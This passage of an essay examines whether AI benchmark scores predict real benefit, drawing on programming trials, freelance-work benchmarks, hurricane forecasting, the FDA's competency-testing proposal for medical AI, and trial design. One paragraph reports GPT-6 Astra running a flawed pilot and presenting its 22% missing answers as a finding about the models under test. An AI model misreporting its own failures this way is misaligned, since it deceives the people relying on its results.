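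(The figures have caused confusion, because a 19% slowdown became an 18% speed-up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, which seems to miss the change of sign. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warns against the opposite mistake of citing the 18% as an established gain.)

METR regards these estimates as very weak evidence, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back some jobs because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any job that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore lost many of the jobs on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

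*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether the effect varied between jobs. The overall speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% for jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports the suspicion that the missing jobs matter, but it can't show how much they matter because nobody timed those jobs.

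The second trial therefore makes a speedup more likely than a slowdown, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. The 19% slowdown is out of date as a description of current tools. But the developers' reluctance to give up AI is only weak evidence of a large benefit, since the first group was equally convinced that AI helped and misjudged its effect by nearly 40 percentage points.

Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It used three AI models to estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours. The contributors were working on the tool that may have helped them, so this is probably close to the best case.

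At a typical company, faster programming can move the delay somewhere else. *Vibe Coding* cites records that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individuals kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. The records have no control group, and Faros AI has a commercial interest because it sells software for measuring engineering teams. Still, the records match what one would expect if companies sped up one step of a process and left the others unchanged. A benchmark that ends when the code passes its tests would measure the gain but not the added review time, bugs and incidents.

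### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark built from real jobs. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 freelance projects, collected from 358 freelancers and worth $144,000 in total. They include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and web applications. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the median project took a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

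| Published | Agent | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and those for November from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). (Press reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元 explains that judges scored only 218 of its projects because American export controls interrupted the evaluation. Counting the other 22 as failures would give 14.6%.)

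GPT-6 Astra can do only about a fifth of a collection of ordinary freelance jobs, although it can solve nearly every problem in Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 when it opened in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

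A FrontierMath problem includes everything the solver needs and has an answer that a computer can check. A freelance project may require someone to open a scanned plan, work in three different programs and notice that the bathroom door can't open. In one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was an untextured lump. The Center for AI Safety also found that AI success rates did not fall as human completion times rose.

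Another reason for the gap is that clients accept or reject whole pieces of work. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, the model meets each with probability p, and the client rejects the work if any is missing. If failures are independent, the client accepts it with probability p²⁰:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the client accepts the work |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
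| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Clients would still reject nearly nine projects in ten if a model improved from 65% to 90% on a test of single requirements, even though that gain would look large. A further rise to 95% would triple the acceptance rate. In practice, acceptance would rise more gradually because failures aren't independent and clients forgive small faults, but the calculation helps explain how scores can climb for years with little practical effect and then suddenly seem to matter.

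In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at their institute, Epoch, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, which they still counted as a failure. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit so tight that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models under test. But Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the evaluation and partly automated it in its daily work. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

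The Remote Labor Index is much more realistic than most benchmarks, but no client is waiting for the work, and its scores don't account for the cost of producing it. People earned an average of $600 per project. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, including the cost of the failures. Someone would also have had to check all the work to find the acceptable projects. With the same budget and a 41.3% acceptance rate, the cost would be about $360, which could be good value for clients who can check work quickly.

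Part of the improvement also came from the workflow. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety used better software around the models and added a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center found that this improved the results. The index therefore measures a model together with a way of using it, and a customer who types the same brief into a chat window may get worse results.

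Clients' behaviour is even further removed from benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. These findings are consistent with a rising automation rate, but they suggest that clients may respond to capable AI by commissioning different work, which nobody could infer from a benchmark score.

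### Where measured skill carried over

Hurricane forecasting is the clearest success. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts as accurate, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. The model then predicted the paths of new storms in the 2026 season, up to September 6, better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026).

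This worked because the test and the job are almost the same. Developers score the model by the distance between a storm's predicted and actual path, the same error forecasters want to reduce. The forecasters are trained and were already comparing several models before issuing a forecast. Even in this case, the score doesn't measure whether people leave the coast in time.

Merali's experiment on office work by consultants, analysts and managers also compared older models with newer ones. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people needed by a further 8%. The gain was larger for analysis and writing than for tasks in which the AI had to operate other tools. Everyone had similar short tasks and used the AI in a similar way, so the trial comes close to varying the model while holding the workflow fixed.

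Even models that are now obsolete produced some gains in ordinary workplaces. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials of an early coding assistant among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate was imprecise. Less experienced developers tended to gain more, which fits with METR's finding that AI slowed experts working on their own code.

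Defenders of benchmarks can fairly object that most of the discouraging trials tested old models. Bastani's pupils used GPT-4, the British patients used models from 2024, and METR's first group used tools from early 2025. The objection has largely proved correct in programming, where the apparent slowdown vanished within a year, but it is less convincing in education, where the trials reported in 2026 range from a substantial gain to a substantial loss.

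If this objection were always accepted, no trial could ever count against AI, because newer models will usually be available by the time results are published. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in 2026, which is quick by medical standards. The same objection would also set aside good results, though developers are less likely to raise it then. The reasonable course is to ask why the trial failed. A newer model may well fix wrong answers, but if the problem was that pupils copied correct answers, a newer model won't solve it by itself.

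### Which claim the evidence supports

Hurricane forecasts and Merali's results show that test scores can predict some real-world benefit. Scores on FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index also rose together, but this is weaker evidence because nearly all measures of AI rose over the same months.

The evidence gives more support to the claim that scores predict how models rank but not how large their benefit is. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges of freelance work with an AI judge, which it had calibrated on earlier models. The AI judge put the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people passed 8.3%. A buyer could have used the AI judge to choose between a new model and a much older one, but would have been badly misled if they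 had used it to decide how many freelancers to replace.

Benchmark rankings are unreliable when the models are close. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 came out slightly ahead when judges compared their work directly. Rankings are also unreliable when the test and the job call for different skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on programming, so someone choosing a model to write code by its mathematics scores would have chosen the wrong one.

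A correct ranking may also make no difference to a particular user. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, yet the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks it is not noticeably better for most everyday purposes. This is one person's judgement, but it is plausible, because a model that already gives good recipes leaves little room for improvement, even if its successor is much better at hard problems.

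The evidence best fits the claim about workflow. GPT-4 lowered pupils' exam marks when they could simply ask it for the answer, but not when it gave hints. Patients got no measurable benefit from GPT-4o, while clinicians who used it through a well-designed alert made fewer mistakes. Both uses in each pair involved the same model, with the same benchmark score, so the score could not have predicted the difference. Within a single workflow, as in hurricane forecasting and Merali's office tasks, better models did bring more benefit. But these cases are few, and only Bastani's trial changed the workflow while keeping nearly everything else the same. It would be rash to claim that scores always predict benefit once the workflow is fixed, particularly as people may check a model's work less when it makes fewer visible mistakes.

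For a developer asked to prove efficacy, a benchmark is therefore more useful for the second version of a product than for the first. Suppose Google replaced the model in its Sierra Leone tutor with one that was better at maths and still gave hints the same way. It would be reasonable to expect pupils in the same teacher-led lessons to do at least as well, and a small trial might be enough to check. The higher maths score would be much weaker evidence that pupils using the tutor alone at home would benefit.

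## Testing competence in place of outcomes

If a model's benefit depends on the workflow, its developer might need a separate trial for almost every use. Medicine has long avoided this problem with doctors, whose work is also open-ended, by testing their competence. Doctors pass exams that sample the job and work under supervision for some years. They then treat patients on their own, including some with problems that neither the exams nor the supervised work covered. Medical boards don't require a randomised trial showing that a newly qualified doctor's patients recover sooner. Competency-based evaluation would judge an AI system in much the same way.

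The most detailed official version of the idea is in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026. The paper is not guidance or policy, and the FDA says it isn't communicating even proposed expectations about evidence. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The agency took comments until October 19.

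### Too many conversations to test

A program that marks lung nodules takes in only one kind of image, so its maker can test it on a few hundred typical scans. A chatbot for patients has to handle whatever people type. If the right advice depends on just 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has kidney disease or skipped yesterday's dose, there are more than a million possible combinations, and patients may also word their questions badly. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA as doubting that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit such products.

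Examiners don't test clinicians on every scenario either, and that is the core of the agency's reasoning as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recounts it. (Innolitics advises device makers, and the author had been urging several of the same ideas on the FDA since 2024, so this is a detailed account but not a neutral one.)

The idea came from outside the FDA. According to Innolitics, the agency cites a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026, an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* the same year, and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It changes their ideas a good deal to fit device law. A state board licenses a doctor to practise medicine and lets the doctor decide what to take on, whereas the FDA clears a product for an intended use and can't license anyone to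 practise. The FDA's version therefore keeps the exam and the supervised practice but doesn't lead to a general licence. Even so, some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### The risk grid

Innolitics describes a grid that would set how hard the exam should be, based on how independently the product acts and how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. The least independent products give information that points to no particular action, such as a heart-risk score. More independent products give information that directs an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or, at the highest level, act with no supervision. Harm ranges from limited to severe.

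Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while telling someone whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain ranks high, even though the product only gives advice. Among products that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. A disclaimer like OpenAI's might still help keep a product from being classed as a device, but it would do little for the maker once the product was classed as one. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a harm. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the same output may carry different risks for a patient and a professional, or for a generalist and a specialist, and that even a plain measurement can be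 risky if the user can't check it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, broadly likes the grid. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the structure "a meaningful conceptual advance." But the Chamber complains that manufacturers and reviewers can't tell exactly where a product belongs, and it asks for worked examples. It also worries that sharp category lines would lead companies to design around the lines instead of the risk. Both complaints seem fair. The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it, but this is less convincing when the reason for doing so is that patients usually can't spot a wrong answer.

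### An insulin assistant, from label to clinic

An AI assistant could help adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their basal (long-acting) insulin between appointments. Each morning the patient would report their blood sugar, and the assistant would reply with a dose, perhaps 22 units instead of 20. This information directs an action, and an error can do severe harm because too much insulin can cause seizures or death. The FDA gives basal insulin advice as an example of high risk.

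The maker would begin by testing the assistant away from patients, which the FDA calls benchmarking. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) explains that benchmarks typically consist of multiple-choice or short-answer questions, but the FDA proposes something closer to an oral exam. Its proposal has ten elements in four groups, and each maker would use the elements that fit its product. The table pairs each element with a test that would suit the insulin assistant.

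| Group | Element | A test for the insulin assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | The patient mentions sweating and confusion. Does the assistant suspect low blood sugar and urge immediate action? |
| Safety | Staying within scope | The patient pleads for a double dose after a birthday party, or asks about antidepressants. |
| Safety | Calibration and deference | Two readings taken a minute apart disagree wildly. Does the assistant admit that it can't tell? |
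| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Is it more cautious with a patient whose kidneys are failing? |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Does it ask about missed doses before it raises the dose? |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Does it know that 126 in American units is the same reading as 7.0 in European ones? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Would someone who reads poorly understand which dose to take? |
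| Generalisability | Robustness | Does the dose stay the same when the patient rewords the message, or sends it late in a long conversation? |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Does it do equally well with different accents and dialects? |
| Agentic conduct | Acting safely through other software | If it can order insulin, does it wait for a person's approval and notice when an order fails? |

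The maker would have to fix its methods and pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the company that built the underlying model. The FDA would apply the same rule to a grader that is a language model. Automated grading would make it practical to run thousands of test conversations, but an AI grader can rank candidates well and still be far too lenient, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge of freelance projects was. Such leniency matters little in a ranking, but it would invalidate a licensing exam because candidates who should fail could reach the pass mark.

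The FDA accepts that benchmarking may not fully establish how a device will perform in real clinical use. It therefore adds what it calls clinical confirmation, by one of five methods that grow more rigorous and expose patients to more risk:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The assistant answers old messages from real patients, and the maker compares its doses with the ones clinicians chose.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The assistant answers live messages in a clinic, but its answers play no part in anyone's care.
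3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors play people with diabetes and talk to the assistant.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians grade its handling of real cases, in some designs without knowing who or what gave the answer.
5. **A prospective study.** Patients use the assistant and researchers follow what happens, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Only a prospective study can show whether patients take the dose the assistant recommends and whether their blood sugar improves. Tests on old messages can't show how patients would answer the assistant's follow-up questions. In a shadow deployment, patients take the clinician's dose, so their blood sugar the next morning doesn't show what the assistant's dose would have done. Actors can answer the assistant's questions, but they don't take the insulin. The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study, but an insulin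 assistant ranks high enough on the grid that requiring one would be reasonable. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker that stopped at an earlier method would have good evidence of the assistant's accuracy but very little evidence of its effect on patients' health.

Someone also has to decide how many cases are enough. The FDA concedes that these studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints" and asks the public how to set their size. If the assistant handles 3,000 realistic cases without one dangerous dose, its true rate of dangerous doses could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, if 10,000 patients consulted it every day, there would be ten dangerous doses a day.

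### The panel and the median clinician

Questions about insulin often have several acceptable answers, so counting correct answers isn't enough. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the FDA's two suggested comparators: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice".

The choice can decide whether a product passes. Suppose a panel agrees on the proper dose in 400 cases, the median clinician matches the panel in 82% of them, and the assistant matches it in 85%. The assistant beats the median clinician but still gives 60 patients a dose the panel would reject. Most of those doses might be two units too low, which hardly matters for a few days, or a handful might be ten times too high. An evaluator who only counts disagreements can't tell these possibilities apart, and there is no reason to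 expect software to make the same kinds of mistakes as a tired doctor.

The median clinician's skill is also hard to measure. If the maker tests 20 randomly chosen clinicians, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the sixth-best score to the fifteenth-best. A maker that tested only 20 could therefore pass or fail by luck, and one that chose the clinicians itself could improve its chances by picking weak ones.

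The median clinician is a sensible standard for a product that replaces clinicians. But a patient who waits four months between appointments and adjusts nothing in the meantime might benefit from a device that performs well below that standard. So comparison with no advice is a better measure of benefit for a product that fills such gaps.

### The finished device and the model inside it

The FDA's preference for testing the finished device, and not the foundation model alone, fits a principle that Innolitics quotes: the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". It also makes practical sense, because the maker of the insulin assistant writes the model's instructions, chooses which medical references it can look up, adds filters and designs the screen. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists changes to such parts among the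 ways a device can evolve. Instructions to the model made a large difference to the Turkish pupils, whose two chatbots both ran on GPT-4.

But the device maker often doesn't control the model or know much about it. It may rent the model from a company that changes it without notice. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of people and a commitment to announce updates.

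Such a file could provide two kinds of information that testing the finished device cannot. Reviewers who know what data the model was trained on can judge whether the data included the exam questions, and if the developer promises to announce updates, the device maker knows when to repeat the exam. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. It is a much weaker check than the approval gate for foundation models that the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended in 2023. The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information, and a developer with plenty of other customers may well choose not to provide it.

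### How far the analogy with doctors holds

A licensing exam works for doctors because a good result on a few hundred questions is evidence of how they would handle thousands of situations the exam didn't ask about. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Doctors have also had similar training, including years of lectures and ward rounds that the exam doesn't cover. And examiners assume a lot about candidates. For example, they don't check whether a candidate will invent a blood result or forget the start of a conversation, because hardly anyone who gets that far would do so.

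Zhu's single factor behind benchmark scores suggests that models' abilities also cluster, in the sense that a model which beats its rivals on one test will probably beat them on another. Licensing a model requires a different inference, that a model good enough on the sampled tasks will be good enough on the rest. A person with GPT-6 Astra's mathematical ability would rarely fail as many ordinary freelance jobs as it does. The inference looks weakest for safety, because Desai and colleagues found little agreement among safety benchmarks.

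Software can be tested on far more cases than a medical student can. Suppose the insulin assistant always gives dangerous advice to people who have just stopped taking steroid tablets, and that these people account for one conversation in 1,000. A random sample of 300 conversations has only a 26% chance of including any of them, while a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. A program could answer 3,000 cases overnight and then answer reworded versions of them, which no doctor could do. A maker can therefore make up for some of the missing inference by testing many more cases, provided that the cases resemble real conversations and somebody reliable grades the answers.

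A medical board also keeps its questions secret and knows that the person who passed is the person who will practise. Innolitics reports that the FDA worries about public benchmarks because models may have trained on them, because scores have little room left to rise, or because the questions don't represent real patients. At the agency's 2024 advisory meeting, according to the FDA summary, a speaker raised the related risk of overfitting, where a system does well on the test set but worse on anything else. The model inside a device may also change after the exam, in which case the model used on patients is not the one that passed.

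Different doctors mostly make different mistakes, so a patient who doubts one doctor's advice can ask another. If 1,000 clinics use the same AI assistant, a patient who gets a wrong dose from one clinic will get the same wrong dose from the next. For this reason alone, a regulator could reasonably demand a lower error rate from the assistant than from any one doctor.

The most important premise for efficacy is that competent practice helps patients. Nobody needs a trial of each new doctor, because researchers have already tested the treatments that doctors give. Insulin lowers blood sugar whoever recommends the dose. If an assistant reliably reproduces a proven method of adjusting that dose, the evidence for the method also applies to the assistant, as long as patients respond to it as they would to a nurse. The British trial of symptom chatbots showed that patients don't always respond this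 way. Still, testing competence is a sound way to avoid repeating old trials when good evidence supports the advice. When nobody has shown that the advice works, an assistant could pass a competence test without helping patients.

### The response to the paper

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments and that commenters disagreed widely about how best to regulate these devices. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, objects to the word "competency". It wants evaluators to test defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a case needs escalating, and to avoid implying that a system has human-like or general competence.

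The gap between the two sides is smaller than it sounds, because the FDA also ties its tests to the device's intended use. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) goes further and regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially verification and validation, the checks that device makers already do to show that a product meets its specification and its users' needs. If that is right, the comparison with doctors adds little to the procedure, but it does affect what a pass means. An evaluator who tests 12 tasks relies on the comparison only when vouching for the whole job rather than for those 12 tasks, and that inference is doubtful for models.

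Provider groups were more concerned about who is responsible for mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, since they argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The analogy with doctors is also weak here, because a doctor who harms patients can lose their licence and their living, and software has neither. If the doctor who uses the software is blamed instead, its maker has less reason to test it well.

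The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, in wording close to the FDA's own. The disagreement over whether new rules are necessary predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, in comments after the 2024 meeting, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

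### Has any generative device passed already?

Published accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses a large language model. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found that the agency did not appear to have authorised one, and MedTech Dive reported that none was on the market. But Innolitics points to a product from UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route on December 23, 2025 (K253281), and says it uses a large language model for a narrow task under a clinician's supervision.

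The likeliest explanation is that they are counting different things. In Innolitics' account, UpDoc's device has "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". The language model talks to the patient, and fixed rules do the clinical work. So the FDA seems to have cleared a device that contains a generative model, but there is no sign that it has cleared one whose generative model makes the clinical decision. (A cleared device also isn't necessarily on sale yet, which may explain MedTech Dive's wording but not the Research Service's.)

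Two other products have moved towards clearance but have not received it. RecovryAI received a breakthrough designation for a patient-facing application in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) reports that the FDA has chosen a therapy device from Limbic for a pilot programme called TEMPO.

UpDoc's design would make the insulin assistant much easier to examine. If a fixed rule set the dose, the maker could check the rule for every possible reading, and the exam could focus on whether the model records readings correctly and detects danger. The exam would still need to be demanding, because even a perfect rule gives a badly wrong dose if the model records 250 when the patient said 150.

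### Competence where no profession sets the standard

Much of the FDA's list would work outside medicine with little change. An evaluator can check whether a tool for drafting leases gives the same answer when a question is reworded, flags questions it can't answer reliably, handles different dialects and waits for approval before sending anything. It is harder to define good work and set the pass mark. In medicine, guidelines and other clinicians provide that standard.

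Competence in law could be tested in a similar way. Examiners could set realistic cases that call for a lease, and experienced solicitors could grade the drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. Teachers' professional knowledge would also have been useful in the Turkish trial. The ordinary chatbot would have passed a mathematics exam, but an exam written by teachers would surely have included a pupil who simply asks for the answer, and the chatbot would have failed it.

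Programmers and designers mostly work without a licence, and employers judge them by samples of their work and a probation period. Both methods carry over to models. The Remote Labor Index already amounts to a median-clinician test for freelance work, and Epoch AI's test of models on its staff's own tasks resembled a job applicant's work sample. A software company could run its own shadow deployment by having a model write fixes that nobody installs and asking reviewers to grade them alongside fixes by people. The test would apply only one employer's standard, though, and a pass at a company with strict reviewers might mean little at a company with none.

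If someone talks to a chatbot every evening about their divorce, it isn't clear which human's competence the chatbot should be measured against. A therapist, a good friend and a divorce lawyer would all handle the conversation differently, and each would probably judge that the other two had handled it badly. If the developer writes the test instead, the developer will naturally test what its model already does well.

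The FDA's scheme poses a further problem for a general chat assistant, because one of the ten elements is staying within scope and the assistant has none. A general practitioner also faces open-ended problems, but only medical ones, and knows when to refer a patient to someone else. A developer could give its assistant a similar scope by publishing a list of the jobs for which it has passed an exam, and by having it tell users when a request falls outside the list. A tenant who asked about an eviction notice would then learn that the assistant had not passed an exam in housing law, and could decide whether to look for a solicitor.

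## How a trial of a general purpose model could be designed

An assistant can pass an exam without leaving its users better off, so proving benefit requires a trial. The trial's designers first have to define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, by specifying which effect they mean, on whom, and compared with what.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, includes a template for checking that a claim is definite enough. The claim has to state who did which task, what access to AI they had, how much a named outcome changed, what the comparison was and how long the study lasted. For an algebra tutor, with invented numbers, it might read:

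> Among 13-year-olds who had fallen behind in algebra, eight weeks of lessons with the tutor raised scores by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34) on a test taken without AI, compared with the same lessons using a textbook.

The template ends with a statement that anything outside this scope needs further evidence. For a general purpose model, nearly everything is outside it.

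### An average over uses

The obvious way to extend the claim to a whole model is to average over everything people do with it:

B = Σ w(u) × d(u)

Here u is a use, such as drafting letters. The weight w(u) is that use's share of all use, so the weights add up to 1. The effect d(u) is how much better off people are for using the model that way instead of doing what they otherwise would have. B is the average benefit.

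Suppose a model has just three uses. It helps people draft letters, makes no difference to people who plan their week with it, and does serious harm to people who rely on it in a legal dispute. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Use | Effect | Share expected before release | Contribution to B | Share after release | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | +0.20 | 0.70 | +0.14 | 0.60 | +0.12 |
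| Planning the week | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Legal disputes | −1.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| **Average benefit** | | | **+0.09** | | **−0.03** |

The model's performance on each task did not change after release. The average benefit turned negative only because more people used it for legal disputes. If planning stays at a quarter of all use, B reaches zero when disputes make up 12.5%.

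A developer can run trials before release to estimate a model's effects in different uses, but can't measure how common each use is until people have the model. Records from the previous model are only a rough guide, because usage shifts quickly. So even a developer who knew every effect exactly might not know whether the model does more good than harm.

The formula also involves two value judgements. Measuring every effect in standard deviations makes it possible to add algebra scores to evictions, but one standard deviation of each may not matter equally. Anyone who publishes a figure for B has judged how much each effect matters relative to the others, and should state that judgement. Using an average also lets small gains offset large losses. In the example, a B of +0.09 means that 14 users in 20 write slightly better letters while one in 20 may lose their home. A regulator could instead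 require that no listed use does more than a set amount of harm. That rule doesn't depend on the shares, and it seems better wherever the stakes are high.

### How many people it would take

For a trial with two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 392 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 requires 1,568, because halving the effect quadruples the sample. Testing twenty uses, with two groups for each, would require 15,680 people to detect an effect of 0.2 and 62,720 to detect an effect of 0.1.

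Those numbers are large but possible, since the Swedish mammography trial enrolled more than 100,000 women. A harder problem is that, across twenty trials, a model that helped with nothing would still have a 40% chance of appearing, by luck, to benefit at least one use. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold for new claims about AI, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. That would cut the 40% to about 5%, but it would increase the required sample from 392 people to about 666.

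Actual trials have mostly been far smaller. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run "human uplift" studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 55 people in each group, an effect must be at least 0.53 standard deviations for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about twice the gain from Google's tutor in Sierra Leone. Testing whether beginners gain more than experts takes roughly four times as many people as testing whether people gain on average.

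Researchers could instead run one smaller trial that doesn't separate the uses. They would give the model to a random half of a broad sample, let people use it as they like, and measure how everyone fares. Detecting a B of 0.09 would take about 1,940 people in each group, and the two groups together would be a quarter of the total needed for twenty separate trials. But the researchers would need an outcome that makes sense for everybody, and a general one, such as people's ratings of their month, would be a crude measure of whether a lease was sound. They would also learn B only for that sample's mix of uses.

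*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes running volunteers through a test protocol and concludes that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It favors rich description of how AI changes what people do, partly because regulators don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. A rule that made release depend on proof of benefit would create that decision, so this part of the argument wouldn't apply. Detailed description would still be useful, because someone who has watched people use a model will have a much better idea of which twenty uses to test.

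### Sharing information between uses

Cancer researchers reduce the number of trials they need with basket trials, which test one drug on several cancers at once. Each cancer is a "basket", and in a trial of a general purpose model, each use would be one.

Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, explain how to analyse such a trial. Researchers can treat each basket separately, which leaves small baskets with very uncertain results. They can pool all the patients, which assumes that the drug works equally well in every cancer. Or they can use a hierarchical model, which assumes that the true effects differ but scatter around a common average. Applied to uses of an AI model, the assumption would be:

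d(u) ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Here μ is the average effect across uses and σ is how much the true effects vary around it. The analysis pulls each use's own result towards the average. If that result has a standard error of s, it gets a weight of σ² / (σ² + s²), and the average gets the rest. (This simple version treats μ and σ as known.)

Suppose there are 100 people in each group for each use, which gives a standard error of about 0.14. The average effect is +0.20, but tenants who took the model's advice in a dispute did much worse than tenants without it, with a result of −0.40. What the evaluator concludes about tenants depends on the assumed σ:

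| Assumed variation between uses (σ) | Weight on the tenants' own result | Estimated effect on tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (separate analysis) | 100% | −0.40 |
| 0.3 | 82% | −0.29 |
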